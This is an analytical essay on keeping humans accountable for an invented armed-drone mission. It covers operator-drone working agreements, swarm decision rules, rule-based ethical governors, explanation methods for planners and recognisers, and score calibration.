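A commander could create a yes-or-no check by setting a fixed limit, for example that the drone may not attack if more than two civilians are within 100 m. This is useful as an outer limit, but meeting it does not show that an attack is proportionate. An attack that endangers two civilians for a trivial gain would meet the limit and may well be unlawful. Verdiesen and colleagues leave "fuzzier norms" such as proportionality for future work.

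To confirm that somebody made the assessment, an inspector can check whether a named person recorded an estimate of the harm and the advantage, what information they used, and how long before the attack they recorded it. A blank entry is in itself a violation. When the entry is complete, a court or a superior officer can examine the judgement, question the person who made it, and decide whether it was reasonable.

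## Dividing decisions between the operator and the drone

A court can question the person who weighed the expected harm of an attack only if someone was given that job. Suppose nobody decided before the flight whether the operator or the software identifies vehicles. After the strike on the farm machine, the operator can point to the software's label, the developer can point to the operator's approval, and the commander can reply that both drone and crew had passed their tests. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of people who work with drone swarms, mainly in disaster response, describes this kind of deflection from designers up to lawmakers. The blame then tends to fall on the operator, who is nearest the machine. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

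If the division of decisions is written down before take-off, a forum can compare what each person did with what that person was supposed to decide. The 40 seconds without a link are another reason to settle the division early. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines human control as supervision by an operator who is aware enough of the situation, has room to decide and can intervene. The mission's operator meets none of these conditions while the link is down. The paper proposes replacing the ideal of control with one of command, to ease the tension between the benefits of autonomy and the reluctance to give up control.

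### Knowing the morally relevant facts

Some ethicists of military technology use the term "moral perception" for knowledge of the morally relevant facts in a situation. For the farm machine, these facts include what kind of vehicle it is, whether anyone is in it and how close the nearest house is. Since the Nuremberg trials, soldiers have not been able to excuse a war crime merely by pointing to an order. Their responsibility also depends on whether they knew, or could have found out, the facts that made the order unlawful.

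A drone operator learns the relevant facts through cameras and software, and could later argue that the screen did not show them. If that is true, it is a fair defence, and the designers have made it harder to hold anyone responsible. Too much information can have the same effect, since a drone with several sensors can circle for hours and send back more data than one person can examine.

Some roboticists conclude that machines should take over because people judge badly under stress. The ethicists replied that armies should design for responsibility by treating operator and software as partners that check each other. They based this partly on what software could not yet recognise, which is a weak foundation because software keeps improving. The better argument is that a forum can question an operator who knew the facts, but it cannot question software, however well the software performs.

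### Two views of one scene

The partnership between operator and drone has a precedent in naval command centres. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski describe a system in which an officer and the software classify and identify the ships and aircraft around their own ship at the same time. The system stores their results separately, compares them, and can alert the officer to any difference. A difference usually means that new information has come in and that the officer's view may be out of date.

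If the operator identified a vehicle as a "farm machine" and the software labelled it an "air-defence vehicle", the alert would be a good reason to look again. There would be no alert if both made the same mistake, which is quite possible because both rely on the same camera. The two identifications also stop being independent if the operator sees the software's label first and adopts it. The tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking is called automation bias. A strict design would hide the label until the operator had entered an identification, which would add a few seconds per vehicle.

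Comparing views does not settle which one the system acts on. De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish four levels of delegation.

- **Advice:** the operator can look up the software's view.
- **Consent:** the software also alerts the operator to differences between the two views.
- **Veto:** the software acts on its own view but informs the operator, who can step in.
- **System:** the software takes over the task entirely.

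If the mission drone had the "veto" level for attacks, it could strike a vehicle that nobody had approved, so it would be a supervised autonomous weapon. The same level might be harmless for choosing a route. A ship's crew has better reasons to delegate the decision to attack, because a missile that appears 30 km away and flies at 300 m per second leaves them 100 seconds to respond. A drone searching for a parked vehicle can usually wait.

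Tasks can also be divided by object. The naval designers' idea was for software to identify the unmistakable contacts and the officer to handle the ambiguous ones. This saves a great deal of work, but someone has to decide which contacts are unmistakable. If the software decides that too, it may assign high confidence to a wrong identification of the farm machine and never refer it to the operator.

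### The test with eight officers

A working agreement is an explicit rule, set before the mission, on which decisions the drone may make and which stay with the operator. In practice, it consists of an order to the crew and matching settings in the drone's software. An army can begin by delegating few decisions to the drone and delegate more as the crew gains experience.

*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) describes a trend towards fewer people handling more information in more complex situations, which risks overwhelming them at busy moments. Adaptive automation is meant to help by moving work to the software when the operator has too much to do.

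*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) describes a test of adaptive automation with eight naval officers in a realistic command environment. It reports an overall efficiency effect of 60 per cent, rising to 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects. The officers liked the working agreements, especially when they had to decide under pressure. Some did not fully agree with the machine's interpretation but said they understood and accepted it. They may have weighed it as a second opinion, or they may have stopped questioning it.

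De Greef and Arciszewski describe what appears to be the same test in more detail. Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy spent one day on briefing and training and another on the trials, which used scenarios of about 20 minutes on a simulated ship. Performance was better with adaptive automation, but the officers' ratings of workload and trust did not differ.

A test with eight officers shows little about side effects. If a problem affected one officer in five, there would be about a 17 per cent chance (0.8⁸) that none of the eight would show it. The test also compared adaptive with non-adaptive automation, so it cannot isolate the effect of the working agreements. Above all, efficiency does not establish accountability, and the reported results do not show whether the officers knew the morally relevant facts or could have justified their decisions to a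 court a month later.

In the runs without adaptive help, officers responded more slowly and left more alerts waiting in smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous contacts, than in conventional warfare scenarios. Yet they did not report a higher workload. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers kept their effort comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the extra risk. One officer said he should have rated his workload at the maximum for much of the time, because he had not got all the work done. A drone operator who feels fine may likewise have stopped watching part of the area, so an agreement on dividing decisions should not rely on operators to notice that they are overloaded.

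Adaptive automation also complicates accountability, because the division of work can change during a mission. A forum would have to establish which tasks the operator and the drone each had at the moment of the strike. Longo warns that operators may not understand why the level of autonomy has changed, and wants them to be able to contest the change. The commander could avoid most of this difficulty by letting the software do more of the flying when the operator is busy, but never approve an attack.

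### Four ethical perspectives on a decision aid

Designers also have to choose which facts a decision aid shows the operator. One group of researchers explored this choice for an unarmed reconnaissance drone in a fictional United Nations peace mission, drawing on conversations with people who had served on real ones. In their scenario, one soldier operates the drone through a tablet and proposes a decision, and a second soldier, the team leader, makes it. The drone plans its own route and flies back to its launch point if jamming cuts the link. The researchers redesigned the drone and the tablet from four ethical perspectives.

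The utilitarian version judges actions by their consequences. The drone scores each possible flight path on the safety of its own troops (*t*), the attitude of the local population (*p*) and its chance of returning (*r*), then calculates the total as *u* = 5*t* + 3*p* + *r*. Flying high scores 2, 0 and 2, for a total of 12. Flying low scores 2, −2 and 1, for a total of 5, so the drone flies high. Coloured bars on the tablet show the expected benefits and harms of an object that the drone could not classify, and the operator can widen or narrow the area and period that the estimate covers.

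In this example the weights make no difference, because flying high is at least as good on every count. But if flying low were much safer for the troops and scored 4 instead of 2, it would win by 15 to 12. Raising the population's weight from 3 to 5 would then make flying high win by 12 to 11. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes a moral decision about every later flight, and a working agreement should name that person.

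The deontological version is based on duties and rights. The drone follows fixed rules, such as staying inside its area, and the tablet lists duties that may apply, such as protecting civilians under the Geneva Conventions. The soldiers can also use the tablet to consult a commander, which leaves a record that can help reconstruct events later. In the relational version, the drone flies around a religious building instead of over it. The tablet shows who manages a hospital and whether people also depend on it for food and water. The version based on virtue ethics reminds the soldiers of qualities such as courage or compassion and shows how an exemplary officer handled a similar case.

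All four versions leave the morally important decisions to the soldiers. The versions mainly change what the soldiers know when they decide and, to some extent, how the drone flies. The relational version probably adds the most for the invented mission, because a commander who knows that a whole village gets its water at the clinic will weigh an attack 520 m away differently. The reminders about virtue seem better suited to a briefing than to the minute before a strike.

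The researchers recommend combining the perspectives, but they present the designs as thought experiments and do not know whether soldiers could use all four during an operation. No trial has shown that soldiers decide better with any of these screens. Some evidence on how to divide decisions between people and software comes from medicine. According to Longo, experiments on sorting casualties suggest that people stay more engaged and comply better with ethical rules when software advises them or takes on delegated tasks than when it sorts the casualties by itself.

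### The agreement for the invented mission

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, groups the measures that keep force under human control into three kinds: limits on the weapon's design, limits on the environment it is used in, and rules for how the user interacts with it. The mission's order already contains the first two, in the target type, the search area and the exclusion zone, and the working agreement mostly supplies the third.

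1. The commander sets the target type, the search area and the exclusion zone. The operator cannot change them in flight.
2. The drone chooses its route within the search area and marks vehicles that match the target profile.
3. The operator identifies each marked vehicle from the picture and confirms or rejects the marking.
4. Only the operator may approve an attack, and each approval covers one vehicle.
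5. An approval lasts 60 seconds. The drone then breaks off unless the operator has renewed it.
6. The operator may withdraw an approval at any time while the link works.
7. If the link fails, the drone may continue an attack that the operator has already approved, until the approval expires. It may not begin any other attack.
8. With or without a link, the drone must break off if the vehicle comes within 525 m of the clinic's reference point.

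Longo recommends a similar division for military reconnaissance, in which software may navigate, map and search within limits, while people make the judgements about purposes, target categories and uncertainty. Rule 3 does not require the operator to enter an identification before seeing the software's label, so the operator's view is less independent of the software's than it could be.

Rule 5 limits how long an approval lasts because the scene can change. At 30 km/h a vehicle covers 500 m in a minute, so one that was well away from the clinic at the time of approval could be close to the exclusion zone when the approval expires. Rule 8 covers the clinic, but no rule covers a school bus that pulls up beside the vehicle in the meantime.

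Rule 7 is the most open to dispute. Its military purpose is to prevent an enemy from stopping any attack by jamming the link for a few seconds. The approved attack then resembles a missile already in flight. A person has chosen the target, so the drone does not become an autonomous weapon under this rule. But unlike most missiles in flight, the drone has not yet released anything and could still turn away. If the operator approved the attack 10 seconds before the link failed, the approval would last through all 40 seconds. A farmer might climb down from the cab during that time, in full view of the drone's camera, and the operator could neither see it nor withdraw the approval.

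The rule also means that an inspector can no longer insist on a working link at the moment of release, and must instead establish that an unexpired approval for that vehicle existed. If the operator had approved the attack 30 seconds before the failure, the approval would expire 10 seconds before the silence ended, and any release in those 10 seconds would break the agreement.

The ethicists who proposed the partnership would hold operators responsible for the terms of their working agreements, which is fair only if the operators help to write them. Here the commander wrote the terms, and so should answer for rule 7 and for the risk that nobody can call off an approved attack. The operator answers for the identification and the approval, judged by the picture on the screen at the time. The review of the strike will find that nobody wrote a rule for what the drone should do if the software's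 confidence in its label falls after the approval.

### Several drones and one attack

The agreement assumes one drone and one operator. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, defines a swarm as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to achieve a shared goal. Launching many drones at once does not complicate accountability in the way a swarm does. When Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with roughly 100 drones in June 2025, each drone reportedly had its own pilot, so an investigator could ask each pilot about one drone.

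A coordinated group of drones is harder for one person to supervise than a single drone. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, lists obstacles to human control that include heavy mental demands on the operator, broken communications and the inherent unpredictability of some swarms. If five drones each marked one vehicle a minute, a single operator would have 12 seconds for each vehicle.

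The drones also need a rule for combining their readings into one decision. *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an opinion piece by Burak Oktenli for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US Military Academy, distinguishes three patterns. In the first, a small group attacks only when every member's own threshold for a target is met. In the second, an operation succeeds if enough of its drones reach their targets. In the third, a leader coordinates and the others follow. The second pattern concerns success more than identification, but designers can apply it to readings by requiring, for example, that three of five drones mark the vehicle.

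The choice affects errors as well as responsibility. Suppose each of five drones correctly marks a real target 90 per cent of the time, wrongly marks a farm machine 10 per cent of the time, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule | The group marks a farm machine | The group marks a real target | Where a person can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% | Confirming each drone's marking separately |
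| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 99% | Setting the required number, then approving the vehicle |
| The leader decides | 10% | 90% | Setting the leader's limits, then approving its target |

These figures make agreement look more reassuring than it is, because five drones running the same software and looking at the same shadow may all make the same mistake. If their errors coincided completely, the group would mark the farm machine 10 per cent of the time under every rule. Different viewing angles would help somewhat, but an operator should not treat five matching labels as five independent pieces of evidence.

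Requiring all drones to agree makes responsibility easy to trace only if people give the confirmations. The Lieber Institute piece refers to small Ukrainian teams early in the war, whose human confirmations were explicit and recorded. If the thresholds are only confidence scores in software, five drones can agree without any person making a decision.

When drones vote on whether to mark a vehicle as a target, a person sets the number of votes required. Whoever chooses three instead of five accepts more mistaken markings in return for fewer missed targets. The operator can still approve or reject each marked vehicle, but has to know if two of the drones disagreed. Otherwise, the operator is approving a summary that leaves out the best reason for doubt.

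A lead drone gives investigators an obvious place to start, and analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes as using a leader and followers. But if the enemy deceives the leader, every follower makes the same error. An operator who approves the leader's target has approved the whole group's attack, perhaps without realising it. Longo's "tracing" condition requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. Here, that includes understanding what the followers will do once the leader commits to a target.

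The Lieber Institute piece argues that engineers and commanders fix the combining rule before the swarm flies, and that if the design never required a human decision, a commander cannot find one afterwards. It therefore recommends that the legal review of new weapons establish where human judgement enters in each mode of operation. This is sensible, but the required number of votes could also be a setting that the commander changes for each mission, and the review would then have to cover the whole permitted range.

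Rules fixed in advance can still lead to an attack on the wrong target. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) describes an American test from December 2020 in which two weapons chose their behaviour from a programmed playbook based on their surroundings, and bombed the wrong target. If the invented mission used five drones, its agreement would need a rule for combining their readings and a limit on how many of them may attack on one approval. As written, rule 4 limits each approval to one target vehicle but would let all five drones fire at it.

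## Making the drone's decisions explainable

Rule 2 of the working agreement leaves the drone's route and the marking of vehicles to the software. Engineers usually write separate programs for these two jobs and have to explain them in different ways. A route usually comes from written rules or from scores given to possible routes, which a person can read. A marking comes from a neural network that learned from thousands of pictures and contains no written rule about air-defence vehicles. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that criticisms of one kind of military AI often fail to apply to another, so people should name the system they mean. In the invented mission, the drone could explain its route and its attack rules correctly and still have marked the farm machine for a bad reason.

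Many of the drone's functions need no special method to explain them. When the drone breaks off because an approval is 60 seconds old, the explanation is the rule and the time on the clock. The 525 m limit around the clinic is just as easy to explain, and so is a rule that sends the drone home when its battery falls below 30 per cent. Designers should keep such functions simple, because although a neural network that learned when to turn back might save some battery, nobody could explain its decision in one line.

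### Explicit rules for the use of force

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Army Research Office, tried to govern a robot's use of lethal force with readable rules. Their "ethical governor" was a program between the robot's control software and its weapons. It contained prohibitions, such as those in the laws of war, and obligations, which came from the rules of engagement and described the attacks the mission required.

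The governor first checked the prohibitions and blocked the attack if any applied. It then checked for an obligation that called for the attack, and blocked the attack if it found none. If the attack passed both checks, the governor compared weapons and firing positions to limit damage to the surroundings. Each rule had a logical condition and a plain-language description, so a blocked attack came with a readable reason. For example, one rule applied when the robot had identified the target and the target was close to a cultural landmark, with the description that the law protects cultural property.

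The mission drone could use the same scheme. One prohibition would forbid attacks on vehicles within 525 m of the clinic's reference point, and the only obligation would require a vehicle of the ordered type and an unexpired approval. After the strike on the farm machine, the explanation might read "Attack allowed: type confirmed, approval 35 seconds old, clinic 1,900 m away." This explanation is faithful, because the program did check those three things. But it doesn't help explain the actual mistake, because "type confirmed" came from the recognition software. Arkin's group stated their assumption that robots would one day identify targets accurately enough, and they demonstrated the governor in simulation.

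*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility advisor", designed partly to answer Sparrow's claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Before a mission, the operator reads every obligation that authorises lethal force and its justification, and ticks a box to accept each one. The program also shows how expert ethicists judged similar past missions. The designers kept neural networks out of the ethical components and prevented the robot from changing its rules through learning during a mission, so that it would operate under the rules the operator had accepted.

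That last restriction is the most useful part of the design because it lets a forum compare the text the operator accepted with the condition the software applied. The operator's tick, like any signature on a plan, is weaker evidence. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code. An operator who sees only the plain-language version could easily miss an error in that translation. It is unclear whether any army adopted the design. Hyman, a science writer, quotes Arkin as saying that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon.

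### Behaviour trees and shorter answers

When a drone has many rules, engineers often arrange them in a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions that the software runs through from the top several times a second. Some branching points carry out their branches in order and stop if one fails. Others try their branches in order until one succeeds. The part of the mission drone's tree that deals with the radio link might try these branches:

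1. If the link works, follow the operator's instructions.
2. If an approval is still valid and the vehicle is outside the 525 m limit, continue the attack.
3. Otherwise, circle and wait for the link.

If the drone circles, the software can report which conditions failed on the way to that branch. This explanation is faithful as long as it comes from the same run of the tree that produced the action. But a large tree may check dozens of conditions before it reaches an action, and an operator has no time to read them all.

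A contrastive question, which asks why the drone did one thing instead of another, makes the answer shorter. If the operator asks why the drone circled instead of continuing the attack, the software can omit that the link failed, because the drone could have done either without a link. It only needs to report that the approval had expired.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a general procedure for producing such answers. It works on goal-plan trees, which are similar to behaviour trees but also record goals and preferences. The procedure collects every goal, condition and preference that led to an action, then removes those that do not affect the choice between that action and the alternative. In an example where an office robot fetches coffee, this reduces six reasons to two. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, when full explanations had more than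 about ten reasons, the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same length however long the full ones grew.

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online, and analysed 104 sets of answers after removing careless or inconsistent ones. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. People trusted both machines more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But when they compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. In two scenarios, one about the drone, people with full explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people with no explanation.

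These results concern opinions about machines that behaved properly, so they do not show whether an explanation would help an operator catch a mistake. Winikoff thinks some contrastive answers failed because they compared the action with an alternative the reader had never considered. This suggests that the operator should be able to name the alternative.

### Why this route and not that one?

A route planner searches possible plans for one with a low penalty score. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) studied what people ask about such plans by showing 15 people three plans and collecting 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". Nearly 90 per cent asked why the plan contained one choice instead of another.

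To answer a user's question about a plan, Krarup and colleagues turn it into an extra condition, such as "the plan must use the valley". The same planner then solves the altered problem, and the user compares the new plan with the original. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes the comparison as a list of the actions that were kept, removed or added, and the difference in cost.

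Suppose the mission drone has marked a vehicle 4 km away and proposes to approach it by a northern route. The operator asks, "Why not through the valley?" The planner adds up the flight time in seconds (*t*), the predicted seconds without a radio link (*l*) and the seconds in view of the marked vehicle (*e*), using weights that the commander has set:

*c* = *t* + 5*l* + 2*e*

| | Northern route | Valley route |
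|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 200 s | 160 s |
| Time without a link | 0 s | 30 s |
| Time in view of the vehicle | 30 s | 10 s |
| Total cost | 260 | 330 |

Both plans end with the same inspection of the vehicle and differ only in the approach. A good answer would be: "The northern route keeps the radio link. The valley route is 40 seconds faster and exposes the drone for 20 seconds less, but it would lose the link for 30 seconds."

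An engineer can test whether this answer is faithful by setting the weight of the link to zero and running the planner again. The northern route's penalty stays at 260, but the valley route's falls to 180, so the planner switches to the valley. If it had kept to the northern route, the link could not have been the deciding factor. The planner chooses the valley whenever the link's weight is below about 2.7. The commander sets that weight, so an operator who objects to the route may be objecting to the commander's weights.

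*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen et al., 2026) presents a similar system for ships that avoid collisions automatically. The program adds up seven penalties and reports only the one on which the chosen course most clearly beats the alternative. For the drone, that would be the radio link. This keeps the message short but leaves out the other route's advantages, which an operator needs to know to disagree sensibly.

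Four experienced ship's officers tried the system in four simulated encounters. They generally found the comparisons useful, especially with several ships nearby, but the explanations also gave them more to process. In one of the harder encounters, three of the four rejected the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to talk to the other ships and take a different course. Four people are too few to establish much, and the simulation gave the software the other ships' exact positions. A drone's planner has to work with less reliable data. If its map puts a ridge in the wrong place, the planner can choose a bad route and the explanation will still accurately describe how it made the choice.

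Answering can also take too long. Krarup and colleagues ran 840 altered problems, and the planner failed to find a plan within the time limit, usually three minutes, in 86 of them. The median delay was less than four seconds for each set of problems, but one answer took 117 seconds longer than the original plan, almost twice as long as an approval lasts in the invented mission. The most common question in the study was why the plan includes a certain action at all. It was also the hardest to answer, as the planner found no plan without the action in 30 of 120 attempts. Jose and colleagues reduce the delay by simulating the next part of the voyage and preparing the explanation before the ship has to turn.

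Some of the altered problems led to better plans than the original, because a planner that stops after a few minutes may miss the best plan. The planner should therefore give "the alternative is worse" as a reason only after working out the alternative.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) points out that when a planner for a machine that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion finds no plan, there may be no valid plan, or the planner may have failed to find one. It proposes a mathematical check that can prove in some cases that no plan exists. If the drone reports "no route reaches the vehicle before the approval expires", the operator should be able to see whether the software proved this or ran out of time.

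Explanations can help before take-off as well. *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design* (2024) describes a system that tries combinations of mission settings, such as the pilot's licence and the time of day, and tells the operator which changes would get a rejected route accepted. In a military version, the designers should prevent this search from changing settings that protect civilians, because the system might otherwise suggest a smaller exclusion zone.

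### When the drone has learned how to fly

Some control software learns by reinforcement. A program tries many actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts a neural network to collect more reward. The finished network, called a policy, takes in sensor readings and returns an action, such as a turn of four degrees. It has no list of penalties for each possible action that an engineer could compare. An engineer can still make the drone take a different action in a simulator and show that the result would have been worse, but this does not prove that the network returned the turn for that reason.

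One approach is to measure how strongly each input influences the action. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) discusses this for software that controls fast air flows. If the most influential sensors sit where the flow carries no useful information, the policy may be exploiting an oddity of its training environment. Similarly, a drone's policy might depend heavily on the time since take-off because every simulated missile appeared in the third minute. Such findings are useful, but the analysis does not change the policy, much of which may remain opaque.

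Another approach is to copy the policy into a readable form. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then trained a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree is a set of branching questions, such as whether the pole is leaning more than a certain amount, and each path ends in an action. Theirs reached an action after at most seven questions. To include emergencies in the training data, they disturbed the network's actions at random and recorded how it recovered.

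The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, as the network had, but it rapidly switched the direction of its push where the network had pushed smoothly. On a drone, that could wear out the motors or blur the camera image. Al-Tamari and Kadour report that the pole swung about 0.5 radians to either side, beyond their failure limit of roughly 0.21, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The experiment is a student project on a standard toy problem and does not show that a tree of seven questions could fly a drone through wind and jamming.

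If the tree replaces the network, its questions are the real reasons for the action. If the network keeps flying the drone and the tree only supplies explanations, the tree is an imitation, and engineers have to measure how often the two agree. A drone that makes ten control decisions a second makes 12,000 in 20 minutes, so even with 98 per cent agreement, the explanation would be wrong for about 240 of them. Those could well include the rare, dangerous moments that an investigator most wants to understand, so the engineers should report agreement in such moments separately.

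A designer can avoid much of this problem by limiting what the learned policy controls. The policy might steer the drone through gusts, while written rules determine where the drone may go and whether it may attack. An investigator would then rarely need to know why the network turned the drone four degrees.

### Why did the software mark this vehicle?

Written rules cannot replace the recognition network so easily, because nobody has managed to write down what an air-defence vehicle looks like from every angle and in every light. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme on explainable AI in 2016 to deal with such opaque software. Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, divides researchers' methods into models simple enough to understand directly and separate methods that explain a complex model's output afterwards. Mohan reports that the simple models had limited practical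 use, and that the mental effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse.

Mohan also mentions a program that recognised horses by the watermarks on their photographs. The mission's recogniser may have a similar fault if most of its training pictures of air-defence vehicles showed long shadows.

An explanation can convince people without accurately describing how the system reached its decision. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, distinguishes tests of the explanation itself from tests of its effect on users. An experiment with software that detects cyberattacks on drones shows why both are necessary. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), people agreed with the software 74 per cent of the time without explanations, 86 per cent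 with explanations on a dashboard, and 89 per cent with a conversational assistant. Appropriate reliance, which means accepting the software's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, improved only modestly.

Fluent text adds to this risk. Wood and colleagues note that companies advertise language models that write narrative explanations for military users. Such a model can turn recorded reasons into a readable sentence. But if it receives only the picture and the label "air-defence vehicle", its explanation of what in the picture led to that label can only be a guess.

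A **heat map** colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the label. An engineer can make one by covering small patches in turn and measuring how far the recogniser's score drops. To test the map, the engineer covers the brightest areas and compares the drop with that from covering random areas of the same size. Suppose the farm machine scores 0.91. Covering random patches lowers this to 0.86 on average, covering the tracks lowers it to 0.88, and covering the shadow lowers it to 0.35. A map that highlights the tracks would then be unfaithful, and one that highlights the shadow would have revealed the fault.

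Engineers should also scramble the network's learned connections and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, the method is mostly tracing outlines in the picture. Some well-known methods fail this test. Even a faithful map shows only which parts of the picture influenced the network, not why. A bright patch on the chassis could mean that the network responded to the tracks, the colour of the mud or the angle of a panel, and an operator will tend to assume the most sensible reason. Covering part of a picture also creates an image unlike any in the training data, so the score may drop partly because the covered area looks unusual.

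**Comparison with stored examples** shows the operator the training pictures that the network treats as most similar to the new one. This can be very useful if the nearest "air-defence vehicle" is a mislabelled tractor. In some designs, the network calculates its label from these similarities, and engineers can test the explanation by removing the displayed examples and checking whether the label changes. In others, a separate program looks up similar pictures after the network has chosen the label, so the pictures may have had little influence on the choice. Engineers can at least check on new images whether the labels of the retrieved pictures predict the network's label.

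People may also compare images by different features than the network does. An operator who sees two vehicles with raised frames will probably assume the network matched the frames, when it may have matched the sand behind them. Showing only examples of the target makes this worse. The screen should also show the most similar known example of a farm machine, so that the operator has a reason to hesitate.

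A **counterfactual image** is an altered version of the picture that receives a different label. If the software removes the raised frame and the label changes to "farm machine", the frame seems to have mattered. As a basic test, engineers can run the altered picture through the same recogniser to confirm that the label changes. A better test uses real photographs of one vehicle with its frame up and down, because image-editing software may change more than it should. For example, removing the frame also removes its shadow, and the label may have depended on the shadow. Engineers can separate the effects of the frame and the shadow by editing each alone.

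There are usually many ways to change a label, and presenting only one can falsely suggest that it was the only reason. A neural network's output can also change after alterations too small for a person to see. A counterfactual based on such an alteration is faithful and should worry the developers, but it gives the operator nothing to look for in the scene.

Whichever of these methods they use, developers should run the faithfulness tests on pictures the recogniser gets wrong as well as those it gets right. A method that gives faithful explanations only when the label is correct would fail in the review of the farm machine, which has to examine a wrong label.

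### What "91%" means

Recognition software usually gives each label a score, which the screen may show as a percentage. The score does not explain the label, but it could help the operator decide how much to doubt the label. For this, the score has to be calibrated, which means it matches how often the label is correct. If the software labels many vehicles as targets with a score of 91 per cent, about 91 per cent of them should be targets. The raw scores of neural networks are often too high, and engineers correct them using pictures left out of the training data.

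To test calibration, engineers sort the results into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of correct labels. A common summary is the average gap over all bands, weighted by the number of results in each:

*E* = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*a*ᵦ − *s*ᵦ|

Here, *n*ᵦ is the number of results in a band, *N* the total number, *a*ᵦ the share that are correct and *s*ᵦ the average score. This summary can hide a serious error in one band. Suppose 140 markings score about 70 per cent and 98 of them, or 70 per cent, are correct. Another 60 score about 91 per cent, but only 45 of them, or 75 per cent, are correct. The average gap is 4.8 percentage points, but the gap is 16 points in the higher band, where an operator is most likely to approve an attack. A buyer should therefore ask for the result in each band.

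Calibration also depends on how common targets are. Suppose that drones see 1,000 vehicles over many missions and that 20 of them are of the target type. The recogniser finds 95 per cent of the targets, which is 19, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 980 vehicles, which is about 20. Operators therefore receive about 39 alerts, and about half are wrong even though the recogniser's error rates are low, because other vehicles far outnumber targets.

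The developers may never have noticed this, because if half the vehicles in their test set were targets, about 98 per cent of the same recogniser's alerts would have been right in the test. A score calibrated on that test set can be badly wrong in the field. In the test, 91 of every 100 vehicles that scored 91 per cent were targets, so that score was about ten times as common among targets as among other vehicles. In the field there are 49 other vehicles for every target, so the odds that a vehicle with that score is a target are about 10 to 49, a probability of 17 per cent.

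An operator who sees "91%" beside the farm machine would reasonably think the software is almost sure, but five out of six such vehicles are not targets. This calculation assumes that targets and other vehicles look the same in the field as in the test, and that only their proportions differ. If the search area contains unusually many tracked farm machines, the chance that such a vehicle is a target could be even lower than one in six.

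The software can correct the score for the expected share of targets, but somebody has to estimate that share. If one vehicle in ten is a target, the same alert has about a 53 per cent chance of being correct. If one in 200 is a target, the chance is about 5 per cent. The estimate therefore matters as much as the recogniser, and a named person should make it and be able to explain its basis later. If intelligence about the area is poor, a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single percentage.

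The operator can also use the corrected figure to work out how much more evidence is needed. Raising the probability from 17 to 95 per cent would take new evidence about 90 times as likely to appear with a real target as with another vehicle. Radar signals traced to the observed vehicle might be strong enough. Ten more frames from the same angle would add very little, because they would show the same shadow.

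## Showing the operator what the drone is doing

The corrected figure of 17 per cent can influence the operator only if the screen shows it before they give approval. The operator also needs to know where the drone is going, why, and what will happen if nobody intervenes. If the screen displayed everything the drone has computed, an operator with less than a minute to decide would miss most of it.

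### Three levels of information

Many designers of such screens start from a model developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It borrows from the theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the things around them, understands what they mean together, and then predicts what will happen next. The model turns these steps into three levels of information that a person needs about a piece of software, called an agent. In the invented mission, the drone might show these messages at the three levels while it follows a vehicle.

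| Level | Message on the screen | What the operator can now check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State, goal and next action | "Following vehicle 3 on the eastern track to identify it. Descending for a closer look in 20 seconds." | Whether the drone is doing the right task in the right place |
| 2. Reasons and constraints | "Marked for its tracks and raised frame. Staying north of the valley to keep the radio link." | Whether the picture supports the reasons |
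| 3. Outcome and uncertainty | "The closer look will show the front but not the rear. About one in six vehicles with this score is a target. If the link fails now, the drone will circle and wait." | Whether to let the drone continue |

With only the first message, the operator could notice that the drone was leaving its area but would have no particular reason to doubt the marking. With the second, the operator can compare the reasons with the picture and perhaps see that the "raised frame" is the folded arm of a harvester, but the message could also make the marking seem more certain than it is. From the third, the operator learns that most vehicles like this one are something else and that the planned look will not show what this one is, while there is still time to ask for a view from behind.

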